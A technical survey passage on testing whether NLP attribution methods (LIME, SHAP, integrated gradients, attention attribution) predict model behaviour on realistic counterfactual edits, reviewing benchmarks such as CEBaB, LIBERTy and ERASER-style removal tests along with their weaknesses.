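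Editing can also help people understand an explanation. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of image classifiers, static concept-based explanations confused 16 participants. Six people edited the image, watched the prediction and the explanation change, and reached a more accurate interpretation. Other participants found this overwhelming because several parts of the explanation could change at once. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly.

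## Can attributions predict behaviour on realistic counterfactuals?

People may fail to predict a model's output from an attribution either because the scores lack the necessary information or because they don't know how to use it. An automated test replaces the human reader with a fixed rule or another model, so that every explanation is interpreted the same way. The impossibility theorems do not establish how often attribution scores correctly predict how realistic edits change a trained model's output.

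### Two documentaries

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) ran such a test on models that answer questions about a passage. Many of the questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers depend on facts from more than one place in the text.

In one example, the model must decide whether two films are both documentaries. The passage describes each film as a documentary, and the model correctly answers "yes". Integrated gradients gives both occurrences of "documentary" high scores. So does DiffMask, a method that learns which words it can hide without changing the answer. A user who saw these scores would naturally conclude that the model compares the two genres.

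The test checks this conclusion in four steps:

1. Form a hypothesis about the model, in this case that it compares the films' genres.
2. Write realistic edits that would change the prediction if the hypothesis were true. Changing "documentary" to "romance" for the first film, the second film or both gives three edited passages.
3. Run the model on the edits and record whether any prediction changes.
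4. Try to predict that result using only the attribution for the original passage.

The correct answer to all three edited versions is "no", but the model still answers "yes" every time. It is under-sensitive to the genres, so the high scores for "documentary" are misleading. Ye and colleagues also tried a pairwise attribution, which scores pairs of words instead of single words. It gave little importance to the pairs that included "documentary". This explanation looked less sensible than the other two, but it matched the model's behaviour on the edits.

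### Turning scores into a prediction

The fourth step needs a rule that converts an attribution into a yes-or-no prediction. For the comparison questions, Ye and colleagues marked the set $P$ of words in the passage that the question compares, such as the two occurrences of "documentary". They then added up the scores that involve those words:

$$F_{\text{word}} = \sum_{i \in P} s_i, \qquad F_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{i \in P \text{ or } j \in P} s_{ij}.$$

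Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the score of a pair. If the total is above a threshold, the rule predicts that at least one edit will change the model's answer.

The best pairwise method was one that the researchers developed themselves. It builds on attention attribution, which applies the idea behind integrated gradients to a network's attention weights. These weights control how much information passes between each pair of words in each layer. The original method scales the weights in every layer from zero to their actual values at the same time. But the weights in higher layers normally depend on what happens in lower ones, so forcing them all at once can distort the gradients. The new version scales one layer at a time and lets the model compute the others as usual:

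$$\text{score}(A_l) = A_l \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_l(x, \alpha A_l)}{\partial A_l}\, d\alpha.$$

$A_l$ contains the attention weights of layer $l$, $F_l$ is the model's output when only those weights are scaled, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Adding the results over all layers gives $s_{ij}$.

Ye and colleagues also tested two kinds of over-sensitivity. One involves "bridge" questions, which take two steps to answer. For example, to say what Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted to be in 1992, the model must identify the father and then find his award. A model that takes a shortcut may look for anybody who won a vote that year. The researchers added sentences such as "Robert Lewandowski was voted to be the World's Best Striker in 1992", which leave the correct answer unchanged. Their rule was to predict that the model would be fooled if a large share of the question's total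 importance fell on its main clause, excluding the part that identifies the father.

The other test used questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with distracting sentences from a 2017 study by Jia and Liang. Here the rule added up the importance of the names and numbers in the question, such as "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". A high total suggested that the model would detect when a distracting sentence was about something else.

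The table shows how accurately each method predicted whether the model's answer would change. The AUROC measures how well the scores rank the cases, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Yes/no (50): accuracy | AUROC | Bridge (50): accuracy | AUROC | Distractors (276): accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner outcome | 52.0% | – | 56.0% | – | 52.1% | – |
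| Model's confidence in its answer | 64.0% | 0.498 | 66.0% | 0.659 | 58.3% | 0.578 |
| LIME | 72.0% | 0.736 | 74.0% | 0.714 | 67.7% | 0.683 |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 0.705 | 76.0% | 0.750 | 65.9% | 0.683 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 0.752 | 72.0% | 0.779 | 61.6% | 0.611 |
| DiffMask | 66.0% | 0.602 | 68.0% | 0.623 | 57.6% | 0.536 |
| Archipelago (pairwise) | 56.0% | 0.532 | 62.0% | 0.575 | 58.6% | 0.562 |
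| Attention attribution (pairwise) | 66.0% | 0.636 | 72.0% | 0.791 | 69.4% | 0.725 |
| Layer-by-layer version (pairwise) | 84.0% | 0.879 | 78.0% | 0.817 | 70.0% | 0.721 |

### How much the accuracy figures show

The new method's lead is clear only on the yes/no questions, where it was correct on about 42 of the 50 and the best word-level methods on about 36. On bridge questions it beat SHAP by one question. On the distractor test it beat LIME by about six questions out of 276, and the original attention attribution did about as well as the new method.

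The accuracies are also too high, because Ye and colleagues chose the threshold for each method that gave the best accuracy on the evaluation examples themselves. On the yes/no questions, the model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.498, so it ranks the cases no better than chance, yet its best threshold gives an accuracy of 64%. This makes 64% a more realistic baseline than 52%, and LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients beat it by only four questions. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and by that measure the new method still leads by a wide margin on the yes/no questions (0.879 against 0.752).

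Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise attributions suit this task better than word-level ones. But two of the three pairwise methods did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on the yes/no questions, so scoring pairs is not enough on its own. The third did better, apparently because it was the only method that calculated attributions layer by layer.

Ye and colleagues also wrote a different rule by hand for each kind of question to connect scores to hypotheses, so a poor result may come from the rule rather than the attribution. DiffMask, for example, gives high scores to many words because it is designed to find everything the model needs to keep, so adding up its scores reveals little. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that another rule might extract more information from those scores.

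The rule predicts only whether any of the edits changes the answer, not which one does or what the new answer is, whereas participants in the human studies had to predict the output for each edited text.

Ye and colleagues report that none of the attribution methods they tested could reveal the model's sensitivity to paragraph order. Reordering the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, possibly because the model had learned that answers tend to be in the first paragraph. Reordering doesn't change any words, so there is no set of words whose scores the rule could add up.

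### Measuring the size of an effect in restaurant reviews

Counting changed answers misses shifts in probability that leave the answer the same. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) compares explanations with the size and direction of the shift in probability. The explanations it evaluates score concepts, such as food quality, instead of words.

Paid crowd workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what each implied about the food, service, ambiance or noise, while leaving everything else the same. They made an aspect positive or negative, or removed any indication of its quality. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating falls from four stars to two. The full dataset has 15,089 texts. Five workers checked each edit, and a majority agreed that the aspect had changed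 as intended for 99% of the edits.

To measure the effect of an edit, one runs the classifier on both versions and subtracts. If $\mathbf{p}(x)$ is the list of probabilities for the five star ratings, the effect of changing $x$ to $x'$ is $\mathbf{p}(x') - \mathbf{p}(x)$. An explanation method has to estimate this list without seeing $x'$. Its error over $N$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,x')} d\bigl(\mathbf{p}(x') - \mathbf{p}(x),\; E(x)\bigr),$$

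where $E(x)$ is the method's estimate and $d$ is a distance. Abraham and colleagues used three distances, because an estimate can be right about the direction of an effect and wrong about its size. Suppose that there are only three classes, that the true effect is (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), and that a method estimates (0.25, 0.05, −0.3). Cosine distance compares only directions, so the error is zero. The difference in length is 0.39, since the estimate is half as long as it should be. Euclidean distance combines both kinds of error and is also 0.39 here.

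The simplest method in the comparison was matching. It looks for another review with the aspect values that the edited review should have, and uses the classifier's output on that review. For the lobster example, it would look for any review with bad food, good decor, bad service and no mention of noise. Averaging ignores the particular review and subtracts the classifier's mean output on reviews with bad food from its mean output on reviews with good food. The S-Learner trains a simple model to predict the classifier's output from the aspect labels alone.

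The other four methods use the classifier's internal representation of the text. TCAV finds the direction in that representation that corresponds to a concept and measures how the output changes along it. ConceptSHAP assigns Shapley values to concepts. INLP and CausaLM remove a concept from the representation and compare the outputs. These are the errors for a BERT classifier:

| Method | Knows the aspect's new value | Direction (cosine) | Size (length) | Both (Euclidean) |
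|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching | Yes | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Averaging | Yes | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | Yes | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | No | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | No | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | No | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | No | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Matching had the smallest error for size and was close to the best for direction. TCAV did no better than random guessing on direction, and ConceptSHAP did worse than random guessing on both direction and the combined measure. Neither TCAV nor ConceptSHAP reliably beat random guessing on direction with three other classifiers.

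Part of the gap arises because some methods do not receive information about how the edit changes a concept. TCAV and ConceptSHAP give the same estimate for a review whether the edit makes the food terrible or removes all mention of it, so they cannot be right about both. Abraham and colleagues also had to adapt these two methods, which were designed to describe a concept's importance over a whole dataset. But missing information does not explain the whole gap, because INLP lacks it too and had the smallest error for direction.

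The measured effects also contain some noise. In one pair from a random sample of the data, the two edits of a review are "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The first was supposed to imply a bad ambiance and the second to give no information about it. The rating rises from one star to five, and the benchmark treats the classifier's whole response to this pair as an effect of ambiance. Such noise may matter less on average. For 176 edits, two workers edited the same original with the same goal, and the ratings of their versions usually differed by at most one star.

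### Building the counterfactuals from a causal model

When a worker edits a review to say the food was terrible and leaves the rest alone, the result may differ from what the customer would have written after a terrible meal, because bad food might also have made the customer less patient with the waiter. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *LIBERTy* that human edits only approximate the counterfactual text. They built a successor to CEBaB in which they control how every text is produced.

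The procedure starts with a causal model, a set of equations that determines how concepts influence each other. In the dataset of job applicants' personal statements, for example, gender affects the applicant's quality rating only through other concepts such as education and work experience. The procedure draws a value for each concept, with some random noise, and gives the values to GPT-4o, which writes the text. GPT-4o also receives a persona and an outline, so the texts do not all sound the same.

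To create a counterfactual, the procedure keeps the noise, persona and outline fixed, changes one concept, recalculates every concept that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. Changing an applicant's gender may therefore change their education. GPT-4o runs without random sampling, so the same inputs should always produce the same text. One of the other two datasets contains interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts the risk of workplace violence. The other contains descriptions of symptoms, from which a model predicts a disease. The texts average more than 300 words.

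Toker and colleagues used these texts to compare explanation methods on five models, from a small fine-tuned classifier to GPT-4o. They averaged the three distances from CEBaB into one error score and added a measure called order-faithfulness, which checks whether an explanation correctly identifies which of two possible changes to the same text raises each class's probability more. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

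| Method | Average error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on the predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, using a model without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
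| Erasing the concept (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching again did well. The best version fine-tunes a model to predict the same label as the classifier, then looks for texts that this model represents similarly. It worked best (with an error of 0.16) when the classifier was DeBERTa, a small model fine-tuned for the same task, and less well (0.48) for GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned for it.

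Counterfactuals written by a language model did poorly, although a 2023 study by Gat and colleagues had found that they beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think they did well there because people and language models both make small edits to the original text, so the language model's version resembles the human version used as the reference. In their view, explanations score well on CEBaB for resembling human editing rather than for capturing a causal effect.

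This criticism goes too far, because a human edit still shows how the classifier responds to the edited text. The two benchmarks measure different effects. An edit that changes only the stated gender shows the effect of that change alone, while a counterfactual like those in LIBERTy shows how a system treats comparable applicants of another gender, including the differences in education that tend to go with it. Matching also has an advantage on LIBERTy because it picks from texts that the same causal model and GPT-4o prompts produced, while the language model it is compared with has to guess how the other concepts would change.

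ConceptSHAP was tested only on overall rankings, which meant identifying the concepts with the largest average effect on a model. Across two cases that Toker and colleagues report, it identified two of the six most important concepts, while the best matching method identified five. For a model that predicts workplace violence, it identified gender but missed department and age.

Researchers can also use the counterfactuals to examine the models directly. Toker and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose language models respond less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned ones, probably because of later safety training. Most of their figures support this, but in the workplace violence data GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models (0.72, compared with a true effect of 0.48).

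Neither benchmark evaluates ordinary word scores, so they provide little direct evidence about LIME or SHAP. They show that methods should be compared with a strong baseline. Running the classifier on a similar real text takes little compute, and few of the more elaborate methods predicted the effect of an edit better than this baseline.

### Language models as readers of explanations

A language model can use almost any explanation, while a hand-written rule can use only the scores it was designed for. Hong and Roth, who replaced human readers with a language model, used GPT-5-mini to predict the answers of three smaller models. They gave it a question, a smaller model's answer and an explanation of that answer, and asked it to predict the same model's answer to a second question. The 1,204 pairs of questions came from a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer.

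Some explanations came from an attribution method based on SHAP, which scored the sentences and words of the passage. A template turned the top-scoring items into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The others were rationales that the smaller models wrote themselves, either step by step before answering or as a justification afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers the predictor got exactly right:

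| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

For Llama, the top-scoring sentence added 16.9 points and a randomly chosen one only 4.5, so the attribution did contribute something. But the top-scoring sentence may have helped for reasons unrelated to how the model works. Hong and Roth describe a predictor that sees the passage, yet the prompts they print contain only the questions, the answer and the explanation. If the predictor had no passage, a quoted sentence gave it facts it needed for the second question. This would also explain why the same evidence helped so little after a language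 model paraphrased it.

The reasoning may have helped in a similar way. When the predictor read Llama's reasoning, its predictions about Llama improved by 24.0 points and its predictions about the other two models improved by an average of 18.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or the task, and perhaps a quarter was specific to Llama.

The results for attributions also depend on which model is the predictor, although an automated predictor treats every explanation the same way. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. Adding one highlighted word to the same sentence nearly halved the gain with GPT-5-mini but made no difference with DeepSeek-R1.

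The second question was also a different question about the same passage rather than an edit of the first. For example, a question about what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015 was followed by one about what type of group it is. This tests whether an explanation helps someone anticipate the model's answers in general, not whether it identifies the words that would change a particular answer.

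### Experiments on ordinary conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested real edits to the kinds of prompts people send to chatbots. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to look for unexpected behaviour. An agent then investigates possible causes by editing the prompt, sampling new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

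In one case, a user gave Google's Gemma-3-27B a script that multiplied a random fraction by `max`, rounded down, and added `min`. With `max` set to 10 and `min` set to 2, the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled Gemma, although they don't affect what the code does.

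The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. Edits that changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points count as having an effect, and those that changed it by 15 points or less count as having none. Even the edits with no effect looked plausible, because the investigating agent had thought each one worth trying.

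The predictor could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into features with short descriptions. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in free text, and an activation oracle answers questions about them. None of the tools helped on the 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma:

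| AUROC for each predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The tools usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described the causal link for only three of 479 edits that had an effect.

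The autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, the user named no channel, but Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of another tool, and changing the default stopped the lookup. The descriptions were about famous streamers, one of whom uses that name. After reading them, the predictor lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

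These results do not show that word scores would fail the same test. Karvonen and colleagues excluded any tool that changes the prompt or the activations, because using one could come close to running the experiment whose result is to be predicted. The same rule would exclude LIME and SHAP, which compute their scores from many small experiments on masked texts.

The test sets a higher standard for attributions. A capable language model reached an AUROC of about 0.81 by reading the conversation alone. Ye and colleagues compared attributions with the majority guess and the model's confidence, but not with a reader who sees the question and passage without scores. Some of what their attributions predicted might have been obvious to such a reader.

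Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on new conversations. The models apparently did this without special access to their own workings, because Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well from the same data.

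Training the models to write out the causes of their behaviour worked less well. The explanations helped weak language models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones because they often contained specific, confident, but wrong claims about edits.

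## Can counterfactual tests rank explanation methods?

Ye and colleagues had to write a separate rule for each kind of question to compare attribution methods. Most comparisons use one general procedure, in which the researcher changes the words that a method scored highest, reruns the classifier, and treats a large change in the output as a sign that the scores were faithful. The method with the largest average change ranks first. The ranking depends heavily on how the researcher changes the words, because deleting, blanking out and replacing them can each make a different method rank first.

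### Removing the top-scoring words

The two best-known removal tests come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the top-scoring words are missing. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, write them as

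$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{q}\bigl[p(x) - p(x_{\setminus q})\bigr], \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{q}\bigl[p(x) - p(x_{q})\bigr].$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the class predicted for the full text $x$. The text $x_q$ contains only the top-scoring $q$% of the words, $x_{\setminus q}$ contains the rest, and $q$ takes the values 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (Mothilal and colleagues define sufficiency differently, by letting the other features vary instead of removing them.)

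*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi et al., 2023) gives the example of a classifier that labels "I like this movie. The acting is great." positive with a probability of 0.7. If the probability is 0.4 without the highlighted words, the comprehensiveness for that choice of words is 0.3.

The main objection, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017, is that the output may fall because a text with missing words is out-of-distribution, not because those words mattered. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, therefore argue for testing with in-distribution counterfactuals. Readers expect scores to reflect what the classifier learned about the task, but its output on a text with missing words may depend on other things, such as which class it tends to predict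 when the input contains little information.

The more words a test removes, the more it damages the text. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that deleting one word lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews and 4.9 on NLI pairs. Removing about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16.4 and 25.7 points. Some of that loss is legitimate, since half a review contains less information than a whole one, but removal tests cannot separate it from the loss caused by the damage.

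One remedy is to delete the top-scoring words from every training and test example, retrain the classifier, and measure how far its accuracy falls. The retrained classifier has been trained on texts with gaps, but as Hsia and colleagues point out, it is no longer the classifier the researcher wanted to explain.

### Refilling the gaps with an editor

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, keep the classifier and repair the text instead. They worked with two classifiers built from Gemma-2b, a small open-weight language model from Google. One was fine-tuned on each dataset, and the other was an off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions. The test has four steps:

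1. Score each word by how much it favours the predicted label over the second most likely one.
2. Mask the top-scoring 10% of the words.
3. Give the masked text and the second label to an editor, which writes a complete text.
4. Run the classifier on the new text. If the prediction has not flipped, mask 20% of the original and try again, stopping at 50%.

A method's score is the average share of words masked, and lower is better. A text whose prediction never flips counts as 50%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three open-weight language models as editors by masking 5% to 50% of the words in ordinary examples and having the models reproduce the originals from the masked text and its label.

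They first checked whether the edited texts looked normal to the classifier. They measured how improbable each of 200 original texts was under the classifier's language model and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. Any changed text above the threshold counted as out-of-distribution. The table gives the percentage of such texts on SST-2, averaged over the five levels of masking:

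| What happens to the top-scoring words | Instruction-tuned: gradient norm | Instruction-tuned: leave-one-out | Instruction-tuned: Kernel SHAP | Fine-tuned: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An editor replaces them | 1.4–8.3 | 1.3–10.9 | 1.7–6.4 | 0.4–2.0 |
| Deleted | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 | 0–0.1 |
| Replaced with a blank token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 0–0.5 |
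| Replaced with an "unknown word" token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 | 0.6–1.8 |

For the instruction-tuned model, the editors solved most of the problem of out-of-distribution texts. Removal tests also compare explanation methods unfairly, because the deletions for one method can damage the texts more than those for another. Deleting the words selected using the gradient norm made 20% of texts out-of-distribution, compared with 81% for Kernel SHAP.

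The fine-tuned model's figures are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model resilient to damaged text, but they also cite research showing that fine-tuned models are worse at detecting unusual text. The threshold is set to flag about 1% of untouched originals, yet it flagged at most 0.5% of texts with up to half their words blanked out. The measure probably doesn't work for this model, so it cannot show that the damage is harmless.

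### Which methods needed the least masking

The gradient norm, which MiCE also uses to choose words, measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's embedding. It did best for the fine-tuned classifier on both datasets of film reviews. The table shows the average percentage of words masked with the smallest editor, Pythia-1.4B:

| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Fine-tuned: AG News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | Instruction-tuned: IMDB | Instruction-tuned: AG News |
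|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random choice for the fine-tuned classifier. On AG News, every method was within about two points of random choice. The gaps were also small for the instruction-tuned classifier, and the best method differed between SST-2 and IMDB. Each figure comes from 200 texts, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

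Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested how stable the rankings were. They ranked the attribution methods separately for each text, then compared the rankings across the three editors and four ways of removing words. For the fine-tuned classifier, all seven produced similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned one, the three editors produced similar rankings, but the removal methods' rankings differed from the editors' and from one another.

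This is good evidence that the choice among these editors matters less than the choice between editing and removal. It doesn't show that the editors' ranking is correct, because all three learned the same task from the same kind of training examples and could share a bias.

### What the masking score measures

The score depends almost entirely on whether a prediction flips. On SST-2, Pythia-1.4B flipped 67.5% of the fine-tuned classifier's predictions when the masked words were chosen by gradient norm and 22.5% when they were chosen at random. A failure counts as 50% masking, so the successful flips must have needed about 26% masking in both cases. The gradient norm's 11-point lead therefore comes from more frequent flips, not smaller edits.

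Whether a prediction flips also depends on how capable the editor is. For the instruction-tuned classifier on IMDB, the two Pythia editors flipped about 30% of predictions when they replaced random words, while the larger GPT-J flipped 55.5%. With GPT-J, the gradient norm needed slightly less masking than random choice (44.0% against 45.8%) but flipped fewer predictions (44.0% against 55.5%), so which method ranks higher depends on the measure used.

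The figures for GPT-J on AG News are inconsistent. With integrated gradients, GPT-J flipped 12% of the instruction-tuned classifier's predictions. Each of the other 88% should count as 50%, so the average cannot be below 44%, but the reported average is 38.6%. The GPT-J results are the only ones for this classifier on AG News in which any method beats random choice by two points or more, but the inconsistency means they are best left out of a ranking.

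The poor results for integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP may partly reflect how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed them. They used five steps for integrated gradients, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues found that a good approximation usually takes 20 to 300. SHAP did much better in Bhan and colleagues' experiments, where TIGTEC changed roughly half as much text when it chose words by their SHAP scores as when it chose them at random. It is therefore too early to conclude that SHAP scores are no better than random ones.

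This test measures how easily editing the features a method selects flips the prediction, which corresponds to necessity. Even an exact SHAP score measures something different. The gradient norm measures sensitivity to change, which is closer to what an editor needs. A method can therefore score badly even if it accurately describes another kind of importance.

Removal tests give conflicting rankings for similar reasons. Chan and colleagues compared four attribution methods on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Leave-one-out ranked first and LIME last on sufficiency. The two swapped places when the same scores, for the same classifier, were judged by how few words one must delete to flip the prediction.

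### Measuring a shift instead of a flip

Long texts make flips hard to produce. In Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024), in *SCENE*, the test measures the change in probability instead. It masks the five top-scoring words and has BERT fill the gaps, without asking for a particular class. "I love this movie, the cast was great" might become "I hate this movie, the cast was awful" or "I enjoy this movie, the cast was mediocre". The main score is the average fall in the predicted class's probability over ten such edits of each text:

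$$\text{soft validity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\bigl[p(x_n) - p(c_{n,k})\bigr],$$

where $c_{n,k}$ is the $k$-th edit of text $x_n$. A second score divides the total fall by the total distance between the edits and the original, so that large rewrites earn less credit.

Zheng and Pamuksuz tested ten attribution methods on three types of neural network and checked the rankings against words that people had highlighted. The rank correlation between soft validity and human agreement was 0.87 for the transformer, BERT's type of network, but only 0.13 and 0.14 for the two older types.

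They suggest that the test's usefulness depends on the type of network, but the length of the reviews is a simpler explanation for the low correlations. The reviews averaged 773 words, and replacing five words never lowered the older networks' average probability by more than 0.0005, so there was hardly any effect to rank.

The 0.87 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the 19 entries in the transformer comparison have identical scores on both soft validity and human agreement, so they are not independent evidence. The highest soft validity is 1.25, but two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the figures must be on some other scale.

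Human highlights are a doubtful standard because a classifier may rely on words that no person would choose. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared agreement with human highlights to the results of a faithfulness test for three language models on NLI pairs. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for each model.

### Tests that share a method's way of changing text

A test can also favour an attribution method because both change text in the same way. Pham and colleagues demonstrated this with input marginalisation, which replaces a word with BERT's suggestions and averages the outputs. Kim and colleagues proposed the method in 2020 and reported that it beat leave-one-out scores, but their test also replaced words with BERT's suggestions.

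Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison with two versions of the test. In both, they changed the top-scoring words one at a time until 20% of the text was different, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output, where a lower area is better.

| Test | SST-2: input marginalisation | SST-2: leave-one-out | NLI: input marginalisation | NLI: leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
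| Replaces words with BERT's suggestions | 0.492 | 0.507 | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Input marginalisation scores higher than leave-one-out when the test replaces words, but lower when the test deletes them. Input marginalisation itself replaces words and this version of leave-one-out deletes them, so each method does better on the test that resembles it. The same bias could affect comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the editor-based test.

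To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues retrained the classifier after changing the top-scoring words. Deleting the top 10% from SST-2 lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% when leave-one-out was used to score the words, and to 76.2% with input marginalisation. This was the only significant difference between the two methods in six comparisons, which varied the share of words changed and whether they were deleted or replaced. With a p-value of 0.037, it would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

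Balkır and colleagues pointed out that input marginalisation also scores easily guessed words too low. For example, BERT can guess each word in "hot air balloons" almost perfectly from the other two, so each word scores close to zero. Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights three times, and these scores stayed near zero, although a faithful score should change when the classifier changes.

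Realistic replacements did help LIME, which removes many words at once. Filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions slightly but consistently improved its results in the retraining tests, although its scores agreed no better with human highlights. This fits the accuracy figures. Removing half of the words does enough damage for repairing the text to matter, whereas removing one does little.

The choice of replacement matters for larger language models too. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top-scoring 20% of words and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts that wouldn't give away the label. They compared the result with 50 random selections of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of these selections that the attribution beat.

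For attention scores from Llama-3.2 on NLI, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the scores appear faithful under deletion but worse than random under replacement. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but replacement did so for most models on long film reviews.

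### Better scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that someone who controls the classifier can raise both removal scores without changing any explanation. They added a wrapper that detects whether an input is a complete text, only its top-scoring words, or the text without those words. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. For the other inputs, the wrapper gives the originally predicted class a probability of 1 when only the top-scoring words are present and 0 when they are missing.

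When the highlighted words are removed from the example about the well-acted film, the wrapper lowers the resulting probability from 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to its maximum of 0.7. On a dataset of film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores from 0.18 to 0.89. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words reached 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without it.

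Few people would install such a wrapper on a real classifier, but it shows that a removal score depends on how the classifier treats texts with words removed, which its behaviour on complete texts does not determine. Two classifiers can have identical predictions and explanations for every real review and still have very different removal scores.

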